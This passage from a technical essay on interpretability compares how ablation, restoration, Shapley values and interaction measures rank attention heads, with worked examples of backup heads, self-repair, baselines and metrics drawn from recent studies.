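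Huang and Marques-Silva object more specifically that Shapley values can rank input features misleadingly. They call a feature *relevant* if it belongs to a minimal set of features that guarantees the model's output, or to a minimal set whose alteration can change it. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), they show that a relevant feature can have a Shapley value of zero while an irrelevant one has a value above zero. As *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) points out, an irrelevant feature is never needed to keep the output or to change it, so ranking it above a relevant one is misleading. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggests that this happens because Shapley values include sets that should not count, which resembles the objection about damaged networks.

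These papers are about input features, but components can produce the same result. Ghorbani and Zou praise the Shapley formula for handling two neurons that help if both are present or both are absent, and do harm if only one is present. Let v be 1 when both or neither are intact, and 0 when only one is. The first neuron to join lowers v by 1 and the second raises it by 1, so each has a Shapley value of (−1 + 1)/2 = 0. Yet ablating either neuron in the intact network destroys the behaviour. The formula considers every combination, as Ghorbani and Zou say, but the effects cancel, so both neurons look useless.

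A defender could reply that zero is the correct share, because the network does no better with both neurons than with neither, so there is no gain to divide. More generally, Shapley values and Huang and Marques-Silva's notion of relevance might measure different things. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) considers this reply and rejects it because a score of zero for a decisive feature would mislead people whatever its official meaning. That is a good reason not to call the score "importance" without qualification, but a weaker reason to abandon the measure. A reader who knows that the score is a share of the gain over a fully ablated network won't conclude that the neuron can safely be removed.

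The proofs show that such cases exist, but not how common they are in trained networks. An experimenter who is already estimating Shapley values can look for them with little extra compute, since ablating each component once in the intact network takes far fewer runs. A component with a large ablation drop and a Shapley value near zero probably has effects that cancel out across contexts, and a paper should report both numbers for it.

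## Where the rankings part: backups and joint requirements

In Sprenger's example, a king drinks poisoned wine and dies, but a second assassin would have shot him if he hadn't drunk it. Two groups of measures score the poison differently. The Pearl-Halpern measure gives it a high score because p1, the probability of death with the poison, is close to 1. The difference measure gives it a score close to 0 because the king would almost certainly have died anyway.

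The difference can be negative. If the poison kills 90% of the time and the marksman 99% of the time, poisoning the wine lowers the king's chance of dying from 0.99 to 0.90. The poison is still the cause of his death if he drinks the wine and dies of it.

Attention heads can be arranged in the same way, with one head producing the honest answer and another that would have produced it in the first head's absence. The argument for crediting the first head is that it has what Sprenger describes as "the capacity to secure an effect in a large variety of circumstances". Similarly, we don't call a vaccine ineffective just because the disease is rare. Sprenger replies that capacities depend on circumstances too. An umbrella is enough to keep you dry, but we would hesitate to call it a strong cause of staying dry in a desert. A yellow fever vaccination makes a large difference to someone who travels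 where the disease is endemic and almost none to someone who stays away, which is why most people don't get one. He concludes that p1 measures sufficiency, which is different from causal strength.

A head's circumstances include the other heads. In the intact network, every head has the same p1, even one that does nothing, so p1 can't measure a head's capacity there. The experimenter first has to remove the backup by ablating the other heads, and then test the remaining head by itself.

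### Five heads and three leaders

An invented network has five heads, A, B, C, D and F. When all five are intact, the behaviour occurs on every prompt.

- On 40% of prompts it needs A or B, and either is enough.
- On 35% it needs both C and D.
- On the remaining 25% it needs only F.

An experimenter can ablate each head from the intact network, or restore each head while the other four are ablated, or calculate Shapley values.

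| Head | Ablated from the intact network | Restored with the others ablated | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | **0.40** | 0.20 |
| B | 0 | **0.40** | 0.20 |
| C | **0.35** | 0 | 0.175 |
| D | **0.35** | 0 | 0.175 |
| F | 0.25 | 0.25 | **0.25** |
| Sum | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1 |

C and D score highest when the experimenter ablates heads, and A and B score highest when the experimenter restores them. F has the highest Shapley value because its 25% is undivided, while A and B split 40% and C and D split 35%.

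The heads rank differently in the two columns because the other heads are intact in one experiment and ablated in the other. Choosing a different formula wouldn't make the rankings match, because the difference, the ratio and PN all rank heads in the same order within an ablation experiment.

Ablation scores omit the A-or-B prompts and count the C-and-D prompts twice, so they add up to 0 + 0.70 + 0.25 = 0.95. Restoration scores count the A-or-B prompts twice and omit the C-and-D prompts, so they add up to 0.80 + 0 + 0.25 = 1.05. Both sums are close to 1 only because the omissions and the double counting nearly cancel. If every prompt were an A-or-B prompt, the ablation scores would add up to 0 and the restoration scores to 2. A sum near 1 is therefore weak evidence that scores can be read as shares.

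Either ranking can mislead an engineer who uses it to decide which heads to prune. Pruning every head with an ablation score of 0 removes both A and B, which eliminates the behaviour on 40% of prompts. Keeping only the heads that work when restored alone removes C and D, which eliminates the behaviour on 35% of prompts.

### What an equal split hides

On a single prompt that needs at least one of heads A and B, each of them has a Shapley value of 1/2. On a single prompt that needs both C and D, each of those heads also has a Shapley value of 1/2. The values are identical even though the network can lose either one of A and B but neither C nor D.

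The *pairwise interaction* tells the two pairs apart:

v(both) − v(first) − v(second) + v(none).

The interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for A and B, and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 for C and D. A negative interaction indicates redundancy, a positive one indicates a joint requirement, and heads whose effects add have an interaction of zero.

With only two heads, the interaction also equals the ablation score minus the restoration score, and the Shapley value is the average of those scores. This is true throughout the five-head network because none of its interactions involves more than two heads. For example, A's interaction with B is 0 − 0.40 = −0.40, and A's Shapley value is (0 + 0.40)/2 = 0.20. The shortcut fails for larger groups. In the earlier example where head G works with either R1 or R2, G scores 1 when ablated and 0 when restored alone, which average to 1/2, but its Shapley value is 2/3.

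An interaction can also come from the yes/no metric. Suppose that two heads each add 2 to the logit difference, and that the model gives the honest answer when the total is positive:

| Logit difference with neither head | With one | With both | Interaction in the yes/no event |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| −3 | −1 | 1 | +1 |

The heads do the same thing in both rows, and their interaction in logits is zero. But on the easier prompt either head is enough, so they look like backups, while on the harder prompt the model needs both. The interaction measured on the event would average to zero over equal numbers of such prompts. Researchers who call two heads redundant should check the logit difference as well as the event, and say which prompts they used.

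### Interactions inside activation patching

The same formula explains why copying a head's output in one direction can give a different ranking from copying it in the other. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, treat a head as one player and the rest of the model as the other. They prove that the effects of corrupting the head in a clean run (noising) and restoring it in a corrupted run (denoising) are related by

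noising effect = denoising effect + interaction,

where the interaction is the output on the clean run, minus the outputs of the two patched runs, plus the output on the corrupted run.

They then ranked all the attention heads in several models by both effects. These are the rank correlations in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019 with 144 heads:

| Task and corruption | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
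| Matching a verb to its subject, one word changed between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| Naming who receives an object, the two names swapped | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | 0.603 |
| Completing a year so that it is later than another | 0.513 |
| Naming who receives an object, unrelated names substituted | 0.509 |

In larger models the agreement can almost disappear. The correlation fell to 0.15 for the task with substituted names in GPT-2 medium and to 0.10 for the year task in GPT-2 XL.

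When the two prompts are similar, the two directions tend to give similar rankings. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove an upper bound on the interaction that depends on how much changing the prompt changes the head's output, how much it changes everything that bypasses the head, and how sharply the later computation curves between the two runs. If the later layers respond linearly, the interaction is zero however different the prompts are. Closely matched prompts therefore make the choice of direction less important, but, as Heimersheim and Nanda warned, they also reveal only the heads that handle the small difference between the prompts.

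The heads that noising and denoising rank differently resemble the pairs in the five-head network. Backup heads score low under noising because their interaction with the rest of the model is negative, as with A and B. Heads that detect a repeated name score near zero under denoising because they matter only while other heads are active, as with C and D.

Scores for single heads also fail to predict the effect of ablating groups of heads. In GPT-2 small, ablating the 26 heads of the known circuit for the names task lowered the logit difference by about 4.7, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Ablating the other 118 heads after the circuit therefore raised the logit difference by roughly 1.

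Vaidyanathan and colleagues also examined 129 small transformers that a compiler had built from ordinary programs. Researchers use such networks to check circuit-finding methods because they already know which components perform the computation. In 99 of the 129, the interaction was practically zero for every component and every pair of inputs. A method could therefore do well on these networks and still rank heads badly in a trained model.

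The two tests don't always conflict strongly in practice. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, studied how the numbers of two symbols in a prompt affect which of two answer words Pythia-410M gives the higher probability. They scored sets of heads on removal (how much of this effect ablating the heads removes) and recovery (how closely patching the heads reproduces it). For one order of the symbols, a single head scored 0.91 on removal and 0.97 on recovery, so it behaved like head F. For another order, they needed twelve heads. Choosing them for both removal and recovery gave scores of 0.66 and 0.76, while choosing them by sensitivity alone gave 0.70 and 0.65. This trade-off was far smaller than the reversal in the five-head network.

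### Self-repair and dormant backups

Language models can compensate for damage, which McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect in 2023. When they ablated an attention layer, later layers changed their behaviour and partly compensated for its removal. When this happens, an ablation score measures only the damage that remains after the compensation.

The best-documented backups are in GPT-2 small, for the names task (the earlier sentence about Mary and Bob). In 2023 Kevin Wang and colleagues described the heads responsible, including three *name movers* that copy the right name into the answer and eight backups that take over when the name movers are ablated. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the right name leads the competing one by 2.57 logits, and that ablating all three name movers reduces this lead by only 0.28, or about 11%. Ablating the name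 movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

Ordinary ablation underrates both the name movers and their backups. The name movers score low because the backups compensate for their loss, and the backups score low because they contribute little while the name movers are active.

Heads A and B both do the job all the time, like two poisoners, whereas a dormant backup, like the marksman, acts only when the others fail. If a backup writes nothing while the name movers work, its saved value from the clean run is empty, and restoring that value in a corrupted run does nothing. Activation patching would therefore give a fully dormant backup no credit. A coalition value would give it credit, because it includes cases where the name movers are ablated and the backup is left intact, so the backup can respond.

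*Conditional co-ablation*, the method that Gong and colleagues propose, looks for heads that become important after others fail. The experimenter supplies a set of primary heads, such as the three name movers, and then, for each other head,

1. ablates that head in the intact model and measures how much the logits change,
2. ablates the primary heads and takes the result as a new reference,
3. ablates the head as well and measures the further change,
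4. scores the head by how much larger the change is in step 3 than in step 1.

In the five-head network, when A is the primary head, B's effect grows from 0 to 0.40 and D's stays at 0.35. When C is the primary head, D's effect shrinks from 0.35 to 0. With one primary head, this change in v is the pairwise interaction with its sign reversed. Gong and colleagues prove that with several primary heads, the change in a head's effect adds up every interaction, of any size, that links the head to the removed set, so the experimenter doesn't have to measure those interactions one by one.

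No score that relies only on activations, gradients and single-ablation effects in the intact model can distinguish a perfectly dormant backup head from an irrelevant one. The proof uses a model in which the two heads match on all three measurements. Identifying the backup therefore requires another kind of experiment.

The method was tested on GPT-2 small by ranking the 141 heads other than the name movers and checking where the eight known backups ranked. Each score below is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head, so a random ranking would score 0.5 on average.

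| What the ranking uses | Score |
|---|---|
| Ablation effect in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Ablation effect after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth in ablation effect | 0.941 |

Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and how much they disturbed the output. Using these sets as the primary heads gave an average score of 0.40. The backups therefore appeared only when the name movers were missing, which damage alone doesn't explain.

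The score of 0.941 still somewhat overstates how well the method finds backups, because researchers originally identified the backups by removing the name movers and seeing which heads responded. A measure close to that original procedure, the change in each head's direct contribution to the right name, scored 0.971, but it requires the experimenter to know which name is right, and conditional co-ablation does not. As a more independent check, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze the selected heads at their outputs from the intact model, so that they couldn't respond. The right name's lead then fell sharply, which shows that these heads carry out much of the repair. They also found that growth in ablation effect was associated with a separate measure of repair in 11 of 12 further test cases, and that heads chosen by this growth completed circuits better than randomly chosen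 heads in eight other models.

The method requires the right primary heads as input. If ordinary ablation is the only tool for finding them, self-repair may hide them too.

### Redundancy in small sorting networks

Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, trained small transformers to sort lists of numbers and tested them on longer lists than those in training. Each network had 16 heads and four feed-forward layers. Ye ranked these 20 components by a gradient-based measure and by single ablation, and called those that ranked much higher by gradient "Gradient Bloats".

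Over ten training runs, ablating one of these components lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points, but ablating them together lowered it by 43.8. In one network, accuracy rose by half a point on average when Ye ablated them one at a time, and fell from 73% to zero when Ye ablated them all together. In another, ablating each one alone lowered accuracy by 9 points and ablating them together lowered it by only 14, so the redundancy varied widely between runs.

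Ye describes the joint damage as 14 times what the individual results predict. That figure divides the joint drop by the average single drop, so even components whose effects added up would have a ratio above 1. The sum of the single drops is a fairer comparison. For four components, that sum would be 12.4 points, still far below the joint drop of 43.8.

"Bloat" is a fair name only if ablating one component at a time is the right test. In a separate experiment on sorting, Ye removed the top two Bloats, which ablation had ranked as unimportant, from each network, and accuracy fell by 25.4 points on average. Removing the top two "Hidden Heroes", which rank much higher by ablation than by gradient, lowered accuracy by only 13.9 points on average. The drop for Bloats varied enormously between networks.

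### A mismatch without any repair

A component may pass a patching test and fail an ablation test even if no other component responds to its removal. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves this for an idealised network in which each component adds a term to the residual stream and a linear function of the total decides the answer. Patching a component shifts the decision score by its *contrast*, the difference between its contributions on the two prompts. Ablating it shifts the score by its *level*, its whole contribution on one prompt, and neither quantity limits the other.

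In a two-head example, each head adds 2 to the logit difference on one dilemma, for a total of 4, and the model picks honesty. On a matched dilemma each adds −1, for a total of −2, and the model picks loyalty. Copying either head's output from the first run into the second gives 2 − 1 = 1, which changes the answer to honesty. Removing either head leaves 2 in the first run and −1 in the second, so no single ablation changes an answer. Each head is therefore sufficient by the patching test and unnecessary by the ablation test, even though neither head's output depends on the other's.

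Ablation can also have an effect when patching has none. A head that adds 5 to the score on both dilemmas has a contrast of zero, so patching it doesn't change the score, but ablating it lowers the score by 5.

Given this example, a head that restores the answer when patched but has little effect when ablated might have a backup, or its contrast might just be larger than its level. To tell which, an experimenter has to check whether other heads change their output when that head is ablated.

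Khemais's result comes from the choice of baseline, not from the interaction that Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe, because a purely additive network has no interactions. Overwriting a head in the honest run with its loyal value lowers the logit difference by 3, and overwriting it in the loyal run with its honest value raises it by 3. Ablation gives a different result from both because it removes the head's term instead of replacing it with the term from the other prompt. Some disagreements between papers therefore come from the baseline, and experimenters can remove them by using the same one, but an interaction would remain.

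Real networks aren't purely additive, because each component's input includes the output of earlier ones. In small transformers trained on an artificial task, Khemais measured how far 39 different ablations departed from additivity. The larger the departure, the worse the idealised model predicted the ablated network's behaviour (rank correlation −0.83). The first 14 ablations seemed to fall into two clear groups, one that the idealised model described well and one that it didn't, but the division disappeared once the other 25 were included.

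In a companion paper, *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, Khemais (2026) looks for the same effects in the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Khemais used patching to find a circuit for the names task in each of five test cases, and one component belonged to all five circuits. Patching and ablation disagreed in most cases, but weakly or not at all in at least one. Interactions between components in different layers were measurable in three of the five cases. Khemais reasonably calls the result "genuinely mixed". Five cases in one model show that the mismatch can occur in an ordinary trained network, but not how common it is.

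### Every combination of ten heads

With few enough heads, an experimenter can measure the whole of v(S) instead of arguing about which part of it to report. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, did this for ten of the heads that GPT-2 small uses in the names task. They ran all 1,024 combinations, replaced missing heads with their mean outputs, left the model's other 134 heads alone, and recorded the average logit difference. For each head this gives 512 different gains, one for each combination of the other nine. These are the extremes for five of the heads, along with the gain when the other nine are all missing:

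| Head | Role | Smallest gain | Gain with the other nine missing | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.6 | Steers attention away from the repeated name | 0.320 | 0.467 | 1.815 |
| 5.5 | Helps to detect the repetition | 0.222 | 0.369 | 1.508 |
| 10.0 | Copies a name into the answer | −0.245 | −0.235 | 0.783 |
| 9.9 | Copies a name into the answer | −0.271 | −0.052 | 0.534 |
| 9.6 | Copies a name into the answer | −1.214 | 0.153 | 0.191 |

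Head 10.0 hurts performance when it is the only one of the ten heads left, probably because nothing directs it away from the wrong name, but it adds 0.783 in its best context. Head 9.6 would therefore rank above 10.0 if each were tested alone, but below it if they were compared in their best contexts. Aghilar and colleagues conclude that "a single scalar per head is not enough".

They also calculated each pair's interaction in every context and recorded its largest positive and negative values. Head 5.5 and the heads that steer attention had an average maximum of 0.383 for joint requirement and almost nothing for redundancy, which makes sense if the steering heads use what 5.5 detects. Head 5.5 and another head that detects repetition had 0.226 for redundancy and nothing for joint requirement, as you would expect of two heads that do the same job.

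Aghilar and colleagues describe pairs of name-copying heads as mainly redundant, but the averages in their ten-head table are 0.272 for joint requirement and 0.165 for redundancy. When they extended the analysis to 26 heads, the averages became 0.203 and 0.236, which fits their description. Whether two heads appear mainly jointly required or mainly redundant can therefore depend on which other heads the experimenter is allowed to remove. Scores for single heads change too. The gain from having head 8.6 alone was 0.467 when the nine other heads were removed, but 0.017 when 25 others were removed.

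Pairwise interactions can miss a joint requirement. Suppose that the right answer depends on whether an odd number of three signals is on, that each signal passes through one head, and that ablating a head replaces its signal with a random one. The model is then right only half the time unless all three heads are intact. The interaction of any two heads is 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0 when the third is ablated, even though the model needs all three, and 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5 when the third is intact. Aghilar and colleagues prove that the standard methods for giving each pair a single score either return zero in this case or spread the three-way effect over the pairs as misleading values of plus or minus 1/4. The theorem covers only cases of this kind.

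Their conclusion about single numbers is right if the aim is to describe the circuit. Ten scores aren't enough to reconstruct 1,024 coalition values unless the heads' effects simply add up. The same objection applies to their own profile of three numbers per head (the gain alone and the two extremes), because an extreme may come from a combination that never occurs in use. But a researcher with a narrower question, such as what happens if one particular head is removed, needs only the number that measures that effect.

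### How each view replies

A defender of necessity can accept every number in the five-head table. A's score of 0 is correct, since removing A alone changes nothing. The effect of removing both A and B has to be measured by ablating them as a pair, which gives 0.40. Such pairs are hard to find because GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 triples, and a group's score still doesn't show how much of the effect belongs to each member. Conditional co-ablation makes the search take much less compute, but only for backups to heads that the experimenter already suspects.

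Sufficiency is more useful to an engineer who wants to remove a behaviour. If heads A and B could each make a model choose loyalty over honesty, ablating A alone would not remove the behaviour, so the engineer needs a list of every head that could take over. Sprenger's umbrella objection is weak here, because the engineer's own intervention creates the circumstances in which B matters. It is stronger against someone explaining the undamaged model, where B's capacity may go unused. A restoration score of 0 for C shows only that C has no effect when restored alone.

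The Shapley value divides the total among the heads, counting each prompt once. The redundant heads therefore get some credit, and the jointly required heads don't get double credit. It is not suited to predicting the effect of a removal, because A's share of 0.20 matches neither the loss from removing A, which is 0, nor the loss from removing both A and B, which is 0.40.

None of the three measures shows which assassin killed the king. If either assassin is enough, v is 1 whenever at least one of them is present, so both get the same scores. Each has an ablation score of 0, a restoration score of 1 (when left in place alone) and a Shapley value of 1/2, although one of them poisoned the wine and the other never fired. To tell a name mover from a dormant backup, the experimenter has to look at what each head wrote in the intact run, which v(S) does not record.

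## What experiments can show about which ranking is right

Any practical test of which measure gives the best ranking is itself an intervention, so a ranking has an advantage if the test resembles the experiment that produced it.

### Deletion and insertion tests

A *deletion test* ablates the top-ranked component, then the top two, and so on, and measures how quickly the behaviour disappears. An *insertion test* starts with every component ablated and restores them in order of rank. Researchers usually compare the results with those from random orders. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) uses deletion to compare five rankings of attention heads, including one by causal effect and one by resemblance to human brain data. Its baseline is five random orders, each kept fixed as more heads are ablated.

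When only one component is ablated or left intact, these tests repeat the experiments that produced the scores. The effect of ablating only the top head is its ablation score, so no other ranking can do better than the ablation ranking at that step. The restoration ranking has the same advantage at the first step of an insertion test. In the five-head network, the ablation ranking is C, D, F, A, B; the restoration ranking is A, B, F, C, D; and the Shapley ranking is F, A, B, C, D. The table shows how much of the behaviour disappears when the top heads are ablated, and how much appears when only they are intact.

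| Number of top heads | Deletion: ablation ranking | Deletion: restoration ranking | Deletion: Shapley ranking | Insertion: ablation ranking | Insertion: restoration ranking | Insertion: Shapley ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0.35** | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | **0.40** | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.35 | **0.40** | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.40 | **0.65** |
| 3 | 0.60 | **0.65** | **0.65** | 0.60 | **0.65** | **0.65** |
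| 4 | 0.60 | **1** | **1** | **1** | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The ablation ranking then loses this advantage and does worst in the deletion test from the third step on. Once C is gone, removing D does no further damage, whereas removing A and B together eliminates both components in a redundant pair.

No ranking of these heads does the most damage at every number of heads removed. The most damaging single head to remove is C (or D, which is equivalent). The most damaging pair is C and F, whose removal eliminates 60% of the behaviour, and the most damaging trio is A, B and C, whose removal eliminates 75%. A ranking that begins with the most damaging pair has F in its first three heads, so it can't also begin with the most damaging trio. A good deletion result, such as Neuron Shapley's with 20 image filters, therefore shows that a ranking is good for removing about that many components.

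It is more informative when a ranking passes a test that differs from the experiment behind it. Saha Roy (2026), in *Characterize Then Distill*, studied the language model Qwen3-14B as it assigned diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries. The first letter of a code indicates a broad clinical area. Saha Roy ranked the model's 1,600 attention heads by how much ablating each one reduced the model's preference for the letter it wrote, with a discount for heads that matter everywhere. The top heads then faced two tests. In one, Saha Roy ablated them together. In the other, Saha Roy copied their outputs into a run on another patient's summary, where the model had chosen a different letter. These are the median shares of the preference that the heads removed or restored:

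| Number of heads | Removed by top heads | Removed by bottom heads | Restored by top heads | Restored by bottom heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.62 | −0.36 | 0.67 | −0.28 |
| 40 | 1.24 | 0.89 | 0.86 | −0.30 |
| 100 | 1.60 | 1.57 | 0.96 | −0.33 |

(A removed share above 1 means that the model switched to another letter.)

The top eight heads, half a percent of the total, did well on both the deletion and restoration tests, although they were ranked by ablation alone. Random sets of eight had no effect on either test. With 100 heads, deletion barely separated the top of the ranking from the bottom, because the bottom group was large enough to include heads that matter to almost anything the model writes. Restoration still separated the two groups clearly.

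The two tests gave different results for small groups of heads involved in another decision, choosing between two similar codes. The top three heads removed 26% of the model's preference but restored only 5%, while the top eight removed 63% and restored 69%. Some of these heads may therefore work only in combination, like C and D.

### Transfer tests

A *transfer test* copies a component's output into a prompt that calls for a different computation, and checks whether this makes the model perform the original computation there. If a head carried a general preference for honesty, copying its output from a dilemma about an affair into a dilemma about money should make the model more honest about the money.

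Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested attention heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The tasks covered arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and clock times. Quirke looked for heads whose ablation damaged one task more than the others, and checked that a simple classifier could tell the tasks apart from the heads' activity. Next, Quirke ablated each head and restored its original output only while the model processed the prompt, or only while it produced the answer. (Restoring it throughout would simply undo the ablation.)

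One head in Qwen2.5 seemed to have a clear role in clock arithmetic. Restoring its output during the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from ablating it. Quirke then copied its output from a prompt about adding times into one about subtracting them, which raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209. Copying the output from another subtraction prompt raised the same log-probability by more, 1.338. The head was therefore carrying general information about clock problems rather than the instruction to add.

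Quirke's main results include eight heads or groups of heads that passed the earlier tests and whose damage was mostly repairable during the prompt, but all eight failed the transfer test. The full test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, with 25 prompts per task, and it may miss some transferable states. To check the method, Quirke injected a direction already known to represent a task. This raised success from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task unclear, but never overrode an explicit instruction.

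A failed transfer doesn't invalidate a high necessity score, because the model still needs the clock head for clock problems. But the failure does count against describing the head as the one that adds, which is how people often summarise such scores.

### What "off" means

An experimenter can calculate p1 from what the component does when it is on, but to calculate p0 they must also choose what happens instead. Comolatti and Hoel illustrate this with a plant that dies because a friend forgot to water it. The plant would have lived if either the friend or the Queen of England had watered it. We blame the friend because we don't take the Queen watering it seriously as an alternative.

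Comolatti and Hoel describe three *intervention distributions*, which are ways to weight the alternatives:

- The observational distribution weights them by how often they naturally occur.
- The maximum-entropy distribution weights them all equally.
- A local distribution includes only alternatives close to what actually happened.

The choice can change a ranking. Suppose a feature has four levels, and the model is honest on 20%, 40%, 80% and 90% of dilemmas when an experimenter clamps the feature to levels 0, 1, 2 and 3. "On" means level 3. When the feature is below level 3, it is at level 0 on 90% of prompts, level 1 on 8% and level 2 on 2%.

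| Distribution of "off" levels | p0 | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Observational | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Local (level 2 only) | 0.80 | 0.10 |

A second feature makes the model honest on 60% of dilemmas at level 3 and on 30% at every lower level. Its difference is 0.30 under all three distributions, so it ranks above the first feature under the local distribution and below it under the other two. The problem affects Pearl's probabilities and the Shapley value as much as it affects the difference, because they also compare the component with an "off" state. Comolatti and Hoel found that their measures responded similarly to noise under all three distributions, but they used a small simulated system, and their result doesn't show that components would keep their ranks.

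Experimenters make this choice when they pick a baseline, the value that replaces a component's output. Resampling the output from a dataset follows natural frequencies, while copying it from a closely matched prompt is a local intervention. Setting the output to zero may give it a value that the component never produces. *Optimal ablation*, which Maximilian Li and Lucas Janson proposed in 2024, uses the constant that reduces the model's performance least.

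Consider a model that answers honestly whenever its logit difference is positive. Head H adds 3 to it on every dilemma. Head J adds 4 on dilemmas about family, which are half of the total, and nothing on the others. The rest of the network contributes −6 on family dilemmas and −1 on the others, so the totals are 1 and 2, and the model is always honest. These are the ablation scores:

| Baseline | H | J |
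|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | 0.50 |
| Mean | 0 | 0.50 |
| Resample | 0 | 0.25 |
| Optimal constant | 0 | 0 |

H always writes the same value, so replacing it with its mean changes nothing. J distinguishes between the two kinds of dilemma, but a constant 4 would work just as well. All of these scores are correct. The zero baseline suits someone who plans to delete a head, and the mean baseline suits someone who wants to know whether the head's response to each dilemma matters.

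*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) reports a pilot study with a small DeepSeek model in which mean ablation barely separated two groups of five heads. Ablating either the group associated with reasoning or the comparison group lowered the score on competition maths problems from about 60 to about 50. The baseline made little difference in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), where ablating the same five heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered performance on school maths problems by about 41% with zeros and 36% with means, compared with 6% for five random heads. Both comparisons fixed the heads in advance and varied only how they were ablated, so neither shows whether the different baselines would rank all the heads in the same order.

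In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) found an error in existing code for removing attention heads, and ranked all 144 heads in GPT-2 with and without the error. An attention layer in GPT-2 joins its heads' outputs and then mixes them with a matrix. Zeroing a head's portion before the mixing removes that head, but the code zeroed a portion of the same size after the mixing, which removes a bit of every head. On a task that involved copying words, the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.057, and the two rankings had no heads in common in their top five. The ranking from the faulty code was wrong because the code did not remove the individual heads it was meant to score.

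### Prompts and metrics

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), Méloux, Portet and Peyrard treat a component's effect as a random variable, because it depends on which prompt the experimenter draws and how they corrupt it. They calculated the exact effect of every connection in GPT-2 small on each of a set of prompts for the names task. The effects varied widely from prompt to prompt, even though the prompts were all of the same kind. They also found that resampling the prompts or changing the analysis settings could produce very different circuits.

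Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured how often the same components recur across prompts. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they listed the top 10% of components by a gradient-based score. They defined the task's circuit as the components that appeared in at least half of the lists. The circuit typically covered 88.6% of a prompt's list when the components were attention heads and whole feed-forward layers, but only 3.9% when they were individual neurons. A ranking of neurons for a whole dataset may therefore describe hardly any of its prompts.

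The choice between logit difference and the probability of the honest answer can also change how heads rank over several prompts. On a single prompt, the two metrics rank heads in the same order, because the probability rises with the logit difference. But suppose that the logit difference is 6 on half of the dilemmas and 1 on the rest. Ablating head K lowers it by 4 on the first half only, and ablating head L lowers it by 2 on the second half only. Averaged over all the dilemmas, K has the larger effect on the logit difference, but L has the larger effect on the probability.

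| Average drop in | K | L |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | **2** | 1 |
| Probability of the honest answer | 0.06 | **0.23** |
| Dilemmas where honesty leads | 0 | **0.50** |

K has the larger effect on the model's internal scores, but L has the larger effect on its answers.

Yes/no metrics also have a floor. GPT-2 small got none of Huang's arithmetic problems right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy, although the log-probability of the right answer could still fall.

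Stronger interventions can make the choice of metric more important. Asiaee checked how closely compressed versions of a small digit-recognising network matched the original after some of their internal values were swapped with those from another image. Three metrics gave similar results when up to 20% of the values were swapped. When half were swapped, agreement was 0.674 measured by matching answers but 0.578 measured by output probabilities, a gap too large to be sampling error. Deletion tests that remove a large part of a network may also be sensitive to the metric.

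### Specificity controls

A head can rank highly for honesty because the model can't write any sentence without it. Saha Roy tested for this by applying the scoring procedure at points in the text where the model wasn't choosing a code, and treating a random letter as the choice. The procedure flagged 309 heads as having a positive effect and 282 as having a negative one, together 37% of all heads. These heads did affect the model's preference for those letters, so they weren't sampling errors, but their effects were unrelated to diagnosis. Saha Roy therefore subtracted each head's average effect at such points from its score. When half of these points served as the control for the other half, the corrected procedure flagged no heads.

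Huang compared the five highest-ranked heads for copying with random groups of five. On prompts not used to choose them, ablating one of the top heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. The top heads clearly mattered more than average, but it was less clear that they mattered specifically for copying. Their effect on copying exceeded their effect on arithmetic by 0.139, which was not quite statistically significant. In a larger rerun, the gap fell to 0.056.

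Li and Subramani made a broader comparison across five models and six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. For each task, they compared the damage from ablating its own circuit with the average damage from ablating the circuits for the other five. Circuits of heads and feed-forward layers were hardly specific to their tasks. A task's own circuit did only 0.7 percentage points more damage than the others with one scoring method and 5.4 with another. For circuits of neurons, the gaps were 29.4 and 26.8 points. Li and Subramani used zero ablation, but reached the same conclusions with mean ablation.

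The larger components passed the usual test of necessity on most tasks, because ablating them did more damage than ablating random components of the same types. But in Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components shared by all six circuits were feed-forward layers, which probably do work that every task needs. A high necessity score for such a layer is correct, but it doesn't show that the layer is specific to the task.

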